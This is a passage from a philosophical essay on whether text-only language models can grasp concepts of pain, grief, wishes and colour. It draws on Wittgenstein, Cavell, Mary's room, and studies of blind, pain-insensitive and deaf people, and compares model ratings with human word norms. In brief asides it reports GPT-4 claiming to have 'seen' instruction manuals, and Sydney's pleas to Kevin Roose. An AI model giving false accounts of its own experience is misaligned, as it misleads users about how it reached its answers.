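| What the speaker goes by | His groans, his limp, what he says | Nothing; she doesn't observe herself first |
| How it can go wrong | She misreads him, or he deceives her | She lies, acts a part or misuses the word |
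| "How do you know?" | A sensible question | Usually a bad joke |
| What it invites | Checking, or asking him | Help, comfort, or doubt about her sincerity |

The contrast is less clear in practice. A patient who tells her doctor that the pain is duller than last week and worse at night is describing it, though she doesn't find out that she is in pain by watching herself limp. Wittgenstein presents the idea that words replace cries as only one possibility.

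A corpus contains plenty of first-person avowals of pain and plenty of third-person reports of it. When someone writes on a forum that his tooth is killing him, a model can learn what tends to come before this and what follows, such as sympathy and the name of a dentist. But the avowals all belong to other people, so the model learns both kinds of sentence as an observer would learn the reports. If a base model generates "I am in pain", the sentence has not taken the place of a cry, because the model never cried. Nor is the model pretending. Wittgenstein says a dog can't simulate pain because the surroundings that would make its behaviour a pretence are missing, and they seem to be missing for a base model too.

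### The diary

According to one short argument, no machine could know what pain is, because each of us knows it from our own pain and a machine has none. Wittgenstein disputes the first of these premises in his private language argument.

Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain sensation. The man cannot define "S", and the sensation has no outward sign. When S seems to have come back, he can compare it only with his memory of earlier occasions, and he has no independent way to check that memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that its report is true. Whatever seems right to the man will be right, so the word "right" does not apply here. Beran emphasises that the man is not even entitled to call S a sensation, because "sensation" belongs to the language he shares with everyone else.

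Some scholars think Wittgenstein meant to prove such a language impossible. Beran prefers a more modest reading, on which anyone can keep the diary as a hobby, but the result isn't a language, and our ordinary words for sensations can't have got their meaning this way. This reading is enough to undermine the quick argument, because if no inner sample fixes the meaning of "pain", a system doesn't lack the meaning just because it lacks the sample.

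None of this implies that people don't have pains. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) points out that Wittgenstein neither affirms nor denies that a hidden "sensation itself" exists. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) reads him as criticizing the habit of dividing the inner from the outer.

A base model is also unlike Wittgenstein's diarist, since other people have used nearly all its words in public. Fenoglio uses the private language argument only as a preparatory step in his case against language models, which seems right. But the public standards for "pain" include winces, limps and cries, and a text-only system encounters these only in descriptions. Wittgenstein says that if people never showed their pains, nobody could teach a child the word "toothache". A learner that doesn't groan could not learn the word in the way he describes in section 244, though there may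 be other ways to learn it.

### A learner with nothing to express

Cavell's claim about wishes is that the child learns what expressing a wish is, and not only the form of words for doing it. One could argue from this that a text-only system can't learn the same thing:

1. To know what expressing a wish is, a learner must know how it differs from merely producing the words, as an actor does, or someone testing a microphone.
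2. A child learns this because "I want the ball" takes over from the reaching and whining that already expressed her wish.
3. A text-only system has no wishes, so it has nothing for the words to take over from.
4. Therefore it cannot learn what expressing a wish is.

Wittgenstein would probably accept the second premise as a description of children. He says that nature and training dispose us to express wishes in certain circumstances, and that the question of whether I know what I wish for before I get it does not arise. A child asks for the ball without first looking inside herself and finding a wish for it.

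But the conclusion depends on the stronger premise that no learner could find the difference in any other way, which is doubtful. Characters in fiction often say they want things they don't. A character might tell her sister that she would love to come for Christmas, then hope on the next page that snow stops the trains. From enough scenes like this, a system could learn to infer who wants what and which expressions are insincere. The argument therefore fails for inferential grasp. It succeeds for participation, but only trivially, because anything without wishes can't express one, however it learned its words.

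As for the third premise, next-token training gives us no obvious reason to credit a base model with wishes. A chatbot that developers have trained to complete tasks is a harder case, because people use words like "want" freely. Wittgenstein offers a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention.

Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes, gives a similar argument about embarrassment. German has several equivalents for "sheepish", which suggest being simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one, a translator must understand that the incident in the story was embarrassing. The notes conclude that a computer would need a sense of self to speak a natural language.

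The point about translation is a good one, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a man in a story waves back at a stranger and then sees that the stranger was greeting someone behind him. The translator needs to work out that he is embarrassed, and she can do that from the story without blushing herself. Someone might still claim that only people who have blushed can learn to draw such conclusions, but that claim would need evidence about learners who haven't, and a correct translation by a text-only system would count against it.

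### The childless and the never-bereaved

People seem able to know what something is without having it themselves. Men without children know what a father is. Novelists who have never lost anyone close to them write about grief, sometimes well enough that widows recognise their own grief in it.

The childless man is a weak counterexample. He has been a child, and has had a father or noticed the lack of one, so he knows fatherhood from a child's point of view. Fatherhood is also not a feeling, although it usually involves feelings.

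The novelist is a better test, because people do feel grief. But someone who has never been bereaved may well have grieved. According to *Grief and the non-death losses of Covid-19*, the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe holds that we chiefly grieve for the loss of life possibilities, meaning possibilities that were integral to the structure of a life. After a death, these are the ones that depended on the dead person's continued presence. On this account, people can also grieve for a partner they never met or a child they never conceived. *Chronic pain and unrecognized grief* uses the same idea to explain why people whose pain never goes away may grieve although nobody has died. A novelist of thirty whose parents are both alive has probably lost a friend, a home or a future she was counting on, and she can start from such a loss and change the details.

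The counterexamples show that a person can lack any one kind of experience and still have the concept of it, but it doesn't follow that she could lack all of them and still have the concepts. A shopper with ten pound coins can lose any one of them and still buy a nine-pound book, but she can't buy it if she loses them all. Even patients who have never felt pain have wanted things and lost things. There is nobody we could ask who has never wanted, lost or felt anything, and it is hard to see how such a person would have learned to talk.

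The weakness of these counterexamples isn't evidence that experience is necessary. Anyone who holds that view still has to say how much experience is necessary, and why losing a friend helps a novelist understand a widow. The novelist presumably didn't learn everything from her own losses. Writers learn from listening and reading, for example, that a widow may go on laying two places at the table, or keep paying for her husband's phone so that she can hear his voicemail greeting.

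Grief may be one of the easier psychological concepts to learn from text. Wittgenstein describes it as a pattern that recurs, with variations, in the weave of our life, and he asks why it sounds odd to say that someone felt deep grief for one second. *The nature of grief* argues that grief is a process, and that the idea of it occurring at a moment is plausibly incoherent. A long novel can follow such a process through several years. Love seems similar. "Love is put to the test, pain not," Wittgenstein writes in *Zettel*, adding that nobody says a pain wasn't a true one because it went away so quickly. A story can show that a man's love was not what he said it was by describing what he did afterwards. A stab of pain can be over in a second, and although a story can record when it came and what the man shouted, it can convey much less about the pain itself.

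### Mary and the public word "red"

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns about the world from a black-and-white television, and comes to know every physical fact about colour and colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. He later gave up this conclusion.

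Some philosophers resisted the knowledge argument by saying that Mary learns no new fact, but acquires a new concept for a fact she already knew. They called such concepts phenomenal, and held that people can acquire them only by having the relevant experience. If such concepts exist, a text-only system without experiences could never have them. It would lack the phenomenal concept of pain, as well as that of red, no matter how many medical textbooks it was trained on.

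Derek Ball, in *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* (2009), replied that Mary already had the relevant concepts in her room. Suppose she had guessed, before leaving it, that seeing red would be rather like hearing a trumpet, and once outside she says, "I was wrong about that." She could have been wrong only if her guess was about seeing red, so she could already think about seeing red in the room. Her word "red" had its ordinary public meaning because she shared a language with people who see colours, much as Putnam's English speakers can talk about elms without being able to identify one.

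The reply is convincing, but having a concept in this sense can require very little, as it did for Luke and the name "Peano". Mary had much more than Luke did, because she could reason about red better than any of us. On a view that David Lewis defended, leaving the room gives her the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine the colour. She can now tell by looking that a tomato is ripe. In the room, then, she had reference and an excellent inferential grasp of "red", but lacked recognition.

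However, Mary, like the novelist, is a poor stand-in for a text-only system because she has experience to draw on. She has seen black, white and many greys, and she has been hungry, bored and presumably curious. David Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. Mary's experience is further from the colours she would have to imagine, but it still gives her a starting point.

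Recognition also works differently for pain than for red. I can tell that you are in pain by looking at your face, but when I avow my own pain, I don't first perceive it and then judge that the word fits. A text-only system can't see your face to recognize your pain, and it can't participate in avowing pain because it has none. Adding a camera might help with recognition, but it wouldn't give the system a pain to avow.

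### Having a feeling and knowing what it is

If knowing what pain is includes being able to reason about it, a baby with colic is in pain without knowing what pain is. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) argues that, conversely, even an AI that had completely mastered the use of language would not immediately gain the psychological states that accompany this mastery in people, because engineers reproduce a function without reproducing the biological structures that carry it out in us. The paper rejects the charge that this is prejudice in favour of human beings, since its claims concern particular language-games. Many features of the body don't matter in typed conversation, but they begin to matter when the conversation leads to activities that depend on bodily movement.

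Whether a model knows what grief is and whether it grieves are questions that need different evidence. If a model can explain why a widower is angry with his dead wife, that is some evidence that it knows what grief is, but hardly any that it grieves. The same goes for internal features that correspond to emotions. A chatbot's statement that it feels sad is weak evidence for either, because people have written that sentence so often. Its denials may only reflect company policy.

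Paul Standish's *Rather More on AI From the Point of View of Ordinary Language Philosophy* (2026) may make the separation harder to maintain. According to Beran, Standish considers that people who apply "thinking" and "intelligence" to AI may underrate the role of affect, and that doing so may change what we mean by "thinking" even in human beings. If thinking well about grief partly consists in being moved by it, then a system that feels nothing also thinks less well about grief. That is plausible for a friend's thinking about what to say at a funeral, but less so for the inference that a widow is someone whose husband has died. Most of what we call knowing about grief falls between these two cases.

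### An attitude towards a soul

Beran (2024), in *Ailments of the Soul*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark about another person: "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." Wittgenstein adds that he isn't of the opinion that the man has a soul. *All Souls* describes a reading on which attitudes are deeper than opinions. On this reading, we wince when people trap a finger, without first examining them and concluding that they have feelings, and the opinions we form about them make sense only against this background. *All Souls* contrasts this with a similar-sounding reading, which it finds in Daniel Dennett's view that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it.

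S. Williams (not Meredith Williams) discusses the remark in *Understanding Grieving for a Chatbot Using Two Concepts From Wittgenstein* (2025). As Beran reports it, Williams argues that relating to chatbots as persons is only a derivative, "parasitic" case of this attitude. A simpler example is perhaps a boy who comforts his teddy bear, which he can do only because he knows what comforting people is like. The user's grief may still be real. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for two years loses possibilities that her life had come to depend on when the company withdraws it. Monti et al. (2026) worry about such attachments. They argue that Replika, a companion chatbot, invites emotional engagement where reciprocity is structurally impossible, and that this risks dehumanising its users.

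Beran's talks with ChatGPT about "melancholic euphoria" concern the same attitude. He noticed that his own position was uncomfortably close to the diarist's. He could not define the quality he heard in certain songs, and he suspected that no one else's description would satisfy him. The chatbot's explanations didn't help, because he might have put them together from a dictionary. If prompted, it could have asked him to be clearer, but he doesn't think this would have counted as urging him. In his view, only someone we can understand as knowing what such an experience is like can urge or commiserate.

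He says that his friends may not make better suggestions than ChatGPT. It proposed "Rebellion (Lies)" by the band Arcade Fire, which he thought hopeless. If a friend had proposed it at one of their music evenings, he would have laughed and called it the most bonkers thing she had said all night, and they would have carried on. With the chatbot, he got bored and stopped trying. Following the philosopher Olli Lagerspetz, he explains the difference by trust, which he takes to be an aspect of how people's attitudes towards each other fit together, not a feeling. Trust lets friends keep talking about something that neither can yet define, and sometimes the phrase acquires a shared meaning as a result.

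This explanation answers the objection that a later model might give Beran better tips. (He did discover the singer Barbara Morgenstern through ChatGPT, but in an unrelated conversation.) It also limits what we can learn about the system from his experience. If the same title is a good joke from a friend and a bad one from a chatbot, the difference isn't in the words, and it may not be in what either of them knows about music. Beran accepts this. He makes no claim about whether chatbots have minds, and says that we are the ones who still lack the concepts and imagination to adopt an "attitude towards a soul" in dealing with them.

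### Acknowledgment

Cavell thought that philosophers who worry about other people's minds expect too much from knowledge and too little from themselves. In *Knowing and Acknowledging* (1969), he says that acknowledging someone's pain goes beyond knowing about it, because it requires me to do or reveal something on the basis of what I know. If I don't know that you are in pain, I may just be ignorant, but if I fail to acknowledge it, I am being cold or indifferent, for example, or I am exhausted.

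Part Four of *The Claim of Reason* contains a story about a craftsman who shows Cavell a very lifelike automaton in his garden. On each visit, the craftsman opens it with a knife to show what is inside. One day it fights him off and shouts that it hurts and that it has had enough. The craftsman snaps his fingers, the automaton goes still, and he explains that he built in the struggling and the words. Cavell imagines calling him a fool for building in too much, because he has built in the passions as well. In another ending, Cavell has trained himself to think of the automaton as having only "feelings", in quotation marks. The craftsman then turns the knife on Cavell and finds clockwork. Cavell must conclude either that he himself has only "pains" or that the automaton may have pains.

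Some readers of Cavell have applied the story to a conversation of about two hours in February 2023 between the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose and Sydney, a chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Sydney asked Roose to stop questioning it and to respect its boundaries, and he kept going. On this reading of Cavell, the matter concerns us if Sydney's words make us wonder whether it had feelings. We don't need to be certain, since we are never certain about each other either, and we ought to have a good reason before we take "please stop" to mean anything other than what it usually means.

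A large corpus contains many people, and many fictional robots, who ask someone to leave them alone. A model trained to continue text would be likely to produce such lines in a conversation like Roose's whether or not anything distressed it. People also learn their words from others, but a child learns to say "stop it" in place of squirming and crying that nobody taught her. Cavell's automaton struggles as well as shouts, while Sydney had only the words. This doesn't prove that Sydney felt nothing, and somebody might still think it wiser to be polite, but it is a fairly good reason to treat our uncertainty about Sydney as different from our uncertainty about a neighbour.

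The argument from acknowledgment is about how we should treat a system, and doesn't settle what the system knows. A torturer knows what pain is, and relies on that knowledge, while refusing to acknowledge his victim's pain. So it doesn't follow from Cavell's view that a system which is never moved by anyone's pain can't know what pain is. But the torturer has been hurt himself, so his example doesn't show that a text-only system could know it too.

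## People who lack a sense, a sensation or a language

People who have never had the experience in question would make a better test than the torturer and the novelist, who both have experience of their own to draw on. Examples include people born blind, people born unable to feel pain, and deaf people who grew up with hardly any language. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2024) explains that such people are informative because almost all children get sights, sounds, language and company together, which makes it hard to tell which of these taught them what.

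### Looking with the hands

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought someone told that marigolds are yellow might repeat it but believe that "yellow" described how the petals felt. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who knew by the age of four that physical things have colours and ideas don't, and that only eyes can detect colours. She also knew that her dog was golden and that grass was green.

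Her use of "look" was more surprising. When an experimenter told Kelli that she could touch a table but not look at it, she just tapped it. When she was then allowed to look at it, she ran her hands all over it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*, when Landau and Gleitman told blind children to look up, the children reached up and explored the space above them, whereas sighted children turned their heads upwards even when blindfolded. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the experiments with a totally blind boy of three and compared "look" with instructions to touch, listen and taste. He also looked with his hands.

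Landau and Gleitman wondered how Kelli could have learned this. Her mother often said "look" when something was within Kelli's reach, but she said "hold" and "give" then too. The sentences containing these words differed more than the situations in which she said them. People say "Let's see if there's any milk" but never "Let's hold if there's any milk", so a learner can tell from the grammar that seeing has to do with finding out. A corpus contains an enormous number of such sentences, so this explanation is encouraging for text-only systems. But Kelli didn't learn to use her hands from a sentence. She already explored things by touch, and she lived with people who kept asking her to look at things.

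### Elephants with fur

Someone can know a fact about colour without making much use of it. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, compared blind and sighted people's judgments of how similar everyday things are. Colour helps distinguish fruits and vegetables, but is less useful for household items. The two groups' judgments were very similar overall, with correlations above 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But the blind participants gave colour less weight when judging fruits and vegetables, even if they could say that bananas are yellow. Asking which of three fruits is the odd one out can therefore reveal a difference that asking what colour a banana is would miss.

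In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied twenty adults born blind and twenty sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants read the names of thirty animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then skin texture, then colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts.

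They wanted to know whether blind people learn what animals look like by remembering what sighted people tell them. If so, blind people should do best on whatever is easiest to describe. To measure this, Kim and her co-authors asked the sighted participants to name their piles and calculated how far they used the same words:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the total number of words that people gave for an animal, and nᵢ is the number of times they gave word i. D is the probability that two of these words, picked at random, are the same. If people gave twenty words for a sheep, fifteen of them "white" and the rest all different, D would be (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 0.55.

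| Sorting by | Shared wording among sighted people (D) | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

The last three columns are correlations. Colour was by far the easiest to put into words, and the groups agreed least about it. Sighted people sorted the animals into piles by colour, such as white or pink, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

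Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, and the mistakes fit this conclusion. Asked whether various animals had skin, fur, feathers or scales, 30% of the blind participants said elephants have fur and 50% said hippos do, as you might if you knew only that these are mammals. Hardly any said that a bird has fur. Asked to pick the odd shape among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Of the blind participants, 63% chose the giraffe, which is the only one that isn't a bird. Inferring appearance in this way works well for shape, less well for texture and badly for colour, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

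Such inferences can also be more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too small to see easily.

Some of the differences between the groups may not come from being unable to see the animals. The groups also disagreed when sorting the animals by diet, which is hardly visual, and the blind participants rated the animals as less familiar, perhaps because they had taken less interest in them. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* gives another reason not to treat sighted people's answers as the standard. It found that blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed most for birds, but it notes that sighted city-dwellers rely heavily on appearance in such judgments, while experts and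 people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. In that respect, the blind participants may have sorted animals a little more as experts do.

### Statistics or inference

Two groups of critics soon wrote to the journal. In *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan argued that Kim and her co-authors had too quickly dismissed what could be learned from the statistics of language. They took word vectors trained only to predict neighbouring words and checked, for example, whether "shark" was closer to "skin" or to "feathers". Distances between the vectors correlated with how people sorted animals by shape, texture and colour, and matched animals to the right covering far more often than chance. They also reproduced much of the classification into birds, sea creatures and so on that blind people were supposedly using to infer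 animals' other features.

Lewis and her co-authors found something similar for words such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". Blind and sighted people's judgments of how these words relate correlated at 0.90. Similarities between the words' vectors correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgments and 0.59 with sighted people's.

In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that blind people probably learn about appearance through language, and said that the dispute was over how. On every dimension, blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the vectors. The vectors also produced errors that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. If you learn that florbs are a kind of bird, you can work out that they have wings without having come across "florb" near "wings".

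In the other letter, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) questioned whether people mention animals' colours at all. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles and found that, for 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the animal's usual one. Speakers mentioned white elephants more often than grey ones, because there is rarely any point in telling someone that an elephant is grey. We should expect blind people who learned from such descriptions to be unsure about colour, so their poor results don't rule out that they learn this way.

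Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Reply to Ostarek et al*, pointed out that blind people don't follow these counts either. When they named an animal's colour, they gave the usual colour more often than the most frequently mentioned unusual colour. They seem to understand that "this crow is white" reports an exception, and that the name "Red Lion Hotel" doesn't describe real lions. This is good evidence that they don't merely count which words occur together.

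Ostarek and his co-authors also objected that the explanation is circular, since blind people have to learn what kind of animal an ostrich is, and they probably learn this from language too. I don't think this makes it circular, but it does limit what it explains. Inference explains how someone who knows that ostriches are birds and that birds have feathers can conclude that ostriches have feathers, but it doesn't explain how they learned those two facts.

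Kim and her co-authors have the better case about people. Their argument is less informative about language models, because the contrast between statistics and inference fits the word vectors of 2019 much better than large networks, which may learn to make inferences if doing so improves their predictions. In their reply to Lewis, the researchers suggest that models would learn more about appearance from text by making such inferences, explicitly or implicitly. Both sides agree that blind people learned from words much of what they know about how things look, and this matters more for text-only systems than how blind people process the words.

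### Why cars come in many colours

Blind people do much better at understanding why things have the colours they have than at knowing which animal is which colour, where the pairings can look arbitrary. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted adults how likely two things of the same kind are to be the same colour. Both groups thought that two bananas or two stop signs would probably match, but that two cars might well not. Stop signs have to be red to do their job, while buyers can choose the colour of their cars. The groups also made similar judgments about objects that the experimenters had invented, so they could not have been remembering what anyone had told them. They gave similar explanations of where colours come from, though the blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow.

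So language seems to have given these people a theory of colour more reliably than it gave them the facts, which is the opposite of what Locke would have expected. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that even an association as odd as red being heavier than yellow can form without sight. People blind from an early age made it too, though less strongly than sighted people did.

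In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked nineteen adults born blind, fifty-nine sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of sixty objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colours helped only one object in each pair serve its purpose. For instance, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

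Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. The average blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, against 0.72 for the average sighted participant. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with each group's. A finer test measured how much the two objects in each pair differed. GPT-4 agreed reasonably well with the blind group (0.60), but its correlation with the sighted group (0.23) could be due to chance. With only thirty pairs, the difference between these correlations may not mean much.

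When Hauptman and colleagues asked for reasons, a blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the books, but its answer about instruction manuals began, "Most I've seen usually have a base color". It had not seen any, so its explanations are poor evidence of how it reached its answers. GPT-4 is also not a clear example of a system trained only on text. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version that way, but human ratings had also shaped it, and OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 as a model that could accept images. At most, the result makes it likely that text contains a good deal of information about how colourful things are.

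Hauptman and colleagues also note that text-trained models now easily name the usual colours of animals, such as brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. People born blind often lack these facts but have the theory. It is an open question whether large language models, which have the facts, have the theory or an enormous store of examples.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can burn a hand or break a bone without feeling pain. The condition is very rare and dangerous, and parents have to teach children who have it to check themselves for injuries that would make other children cry. Wittgenstein asked whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain", and these patients come as close as anyone to being that person.

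Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?*, compared how a small group of such patients and people with normal sensitivity judged other people's pain. The patients' judgments were normal when the researchers described painful situations in words and asked how much each would hurt. They were also about as likely as the other group to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt in which nobody's face or voice showed pain, they gave lower ratings on average, disagreed more with one another and felt less distress.

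Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy attributed more pain to others, both from faces and from the clips. The researchers found no such link in the comparison group. Perhaps people who have felt pain can judge an injury from their own memories, while a patient has to make an effort to take the other person's suffering seriously. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits what happened with the clips, where the patients had no reaction to go by.

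These patients seem to make normal inferences about pain, so feeling pain isn't necessary for that. They also have most of the ability to recognise it in others. They had difficulty when they had to judge pain from the sight of an injury alone, which a text-only system couldn't attempt. Such a system could at most judge from a description of the injury, and the patients did well with descriptions.

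The patients might not have learned as much about pain from reading alone. They grew up among people who winced, swore, limped and told them to be careful. They have presumably been frightened, tired and sad, so some of what makes pain bad may be familiar to them. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex respond both to one's own pain and to other people's. Danziger and colleagues reported in 2009 that these regions responded normally when such patients saw others in pain. The patients may therefore feel something when they see others in pain, even if they don't feel pain themselves.

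### Signs for thinking

The false-belief task is the standard test of whether a child understands that people can be wrong. In the story, Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Three-year-olds usually say the box, where it is, but most five-year-olds say the basket, where Sally thinks it is. Sally's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without considering what Sally thinks. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story.

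Studies of deaf children can show whether language affects how children do on tests of theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think. Most deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born, so these children often get little language in their early years. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 176 deaf children between about four and eight years old. Those with deaf parents, who had signed with them from the start, did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were behind, even on versions of the task that needed little language, so deafness itself can't be the cause of the delay.

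A more extreme case comes from Nicaragua, where until the late 1970s most deaf people grew up apart from one another and communicated with their families through home-made gestures. Then a school in Managua brought many deaf children together, and they began to create a sign language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how the language developed a hierarchical grammar within two cohorts of pupils, largely through those who had joined as young children. The first cohort had learned an early, simpler form and still used it as adults.

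Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, studied members of both cohorts over two years. They recorded how often the signers used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and gave them a false-belief task that relied very little on language. The older signers, although adults, used few such signs and did badly on the task. The younger signers used more of them and did better on the task. Over the two years, some signers began to use more mental-state signs, and their results on the task also improved.

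The older signers had spent more than twenty years among other people and had presumably kept secrets, played tricks and been tricked, yet they failed a test that hearing five-year-olds pass. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language promotes an understanding of false beliefs beyond what social experience provides. This result counts against the view that words only label what we already know from living with people.

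The study had few participants and did not randomly assign them to learn new signs. Signers whose language grew probably also spent more time with other signers, and that contact may have helped them on the task as much as the new vocabulary did. The adults who failed the task may also have understood why a friend would look for something in the wrong place, but struggled to choose the right ending to an experimenter's story.

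What exactly language contributes is also unclear. Jill de Villiers, one of Schick's co-authors, has emphasised grammar. "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" can be true even when the marble is somewhere else, and a learner who can handle sentences like this has a way to represent a belief that differs from the facts. Schick and colleagues found that both vocabulary and the understanding of such sentences predicted success. Others have emphasised conversation, in which a child repeatedly discovers that people know and want different things from her. A corpus contains many sentences about what people think, as well as other people's conversations, but a text-only system gets no feedback when somebody misunderstands it.

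### What carries over to a machine

People born blind can learn about colour from words, which shows that sight is not necessary. In one respect they are better evidence of this than Mary, who could see. But they have other senses to learn with, so their success does not show that a text-only system can learn about colour too. Locke thought that a blind person could understand a description of a statue's shape, having felt shapes before, and blind and sighted people agreed most about the animals' shapes.

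In a recent preregistered experiment, reported in *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants tried to convey words by silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for things people hold. Blind and sighted people alike can mime peeling a banana because they have done it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes ratings of how strongly words involve each of six senses. The ratings suggest that touch makes up for some of what vision would have supplied. A text-only system has no other sense that could compensate in this way.

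*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. A blind person can find out by trying it, but a model has no body to try it with. On the paper's 1,400 questions about perception, people scored 86% and the best model 69%, though the models came out before mid-2025, so that model score is probably out of date. Yang and her co-authors also compared four text-only models with versions that developers had trained further with images, and the images raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points. This suggests that pictures, at least as those developers used them, help a model much less than having a body helps a blind person.

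The opposite argument, that text cannot teach what people without a sense fail to learn, is no safer. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty, which is three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model gets in training. In research that Hauptman and colleagues cite, half of the blind participants did not call bananas yellow. That fact is easy to put into words, so they must have heard too little about the colour of bananas or had no reason to remember it. A model trained on every cookery book and children's encyclopaedia online has had far more exposure to such facts.

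The Nicaraguan signers were in almost the opposite position to a text-only system. They had bodies, families and a social life but few signs for thoughts, whereas the system has more sentences about thoughts than anyone could read but no body or social life. The signers' difficulties show that taking part in social life doesn't guarantee an inferential grasp of belief, and that language can contribute to it. They don't show that language alone would have been enough, because everyone who learned the new signs already had people to use them with.

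## Comparisons of word concepts in people and models

Researchers can compare people's concepts with a model's by asking both the same questions about the same words. Psychologists already have large collections of people's answers, called norms, which they use to choose words for experiments. The questions are simple, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is or how much you experience the thing by smelling it. Since the answers are numbers or a few words, these comparisons mainly test inferential grasp. They can't test recognition, because the model is never shown the things the words refer to.

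### Ratings of taste, touch and excitement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 English words. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people had rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine their meanings are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body. They had also rated how much they experience it through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or torso.

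The main training of GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 used only text, while that of GPT-4 and Gemini also used images. All four models date from 2023, and none is a base model. When the researchers gave GPT models the Lancaster questions, their answers kept including the disclaimer that a model has no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience each thing instead of how much "you" do. As a result, the study compares people's reports of their own experience with the models' predictions of what people report.

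On most of the Glasgow scales, the models' ratings were close to people's. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.90 with people's average ratings, and its ratings of excitement at 0.64. A model can evidently learn which words people find exciting, presumably without ever having been excited. Agreement was significantly lower on ratings involving the senses and parts of the body.

Xu, Peng and their co-authors also measured how well individual people agree with one another, and checked whether each model agreed with people equally well. There was no shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the Glasgow scales, but this was true of only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for parts of the body, all six from GPT-4. The text-trained models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, fell short on every sense and every part of the body. Their shortfall is more striking because the standard is not very demanding.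 A model that always gives the typical answer will agree with each person better than two people with their own quirks agree with each other.

### Distances between words

Comparing ratings one scale at a time can miss how features combine. People may rate pasta and roses equally high for smell, but pasta is much more like noodles than roses are. The study therefore also used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between words instead of the ratings.

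Suppose that a woman and a model each rate three words from 0 to 5, first for taste and then for smell (these ratings are invented):

| | Pasta | Noodles | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 5 |
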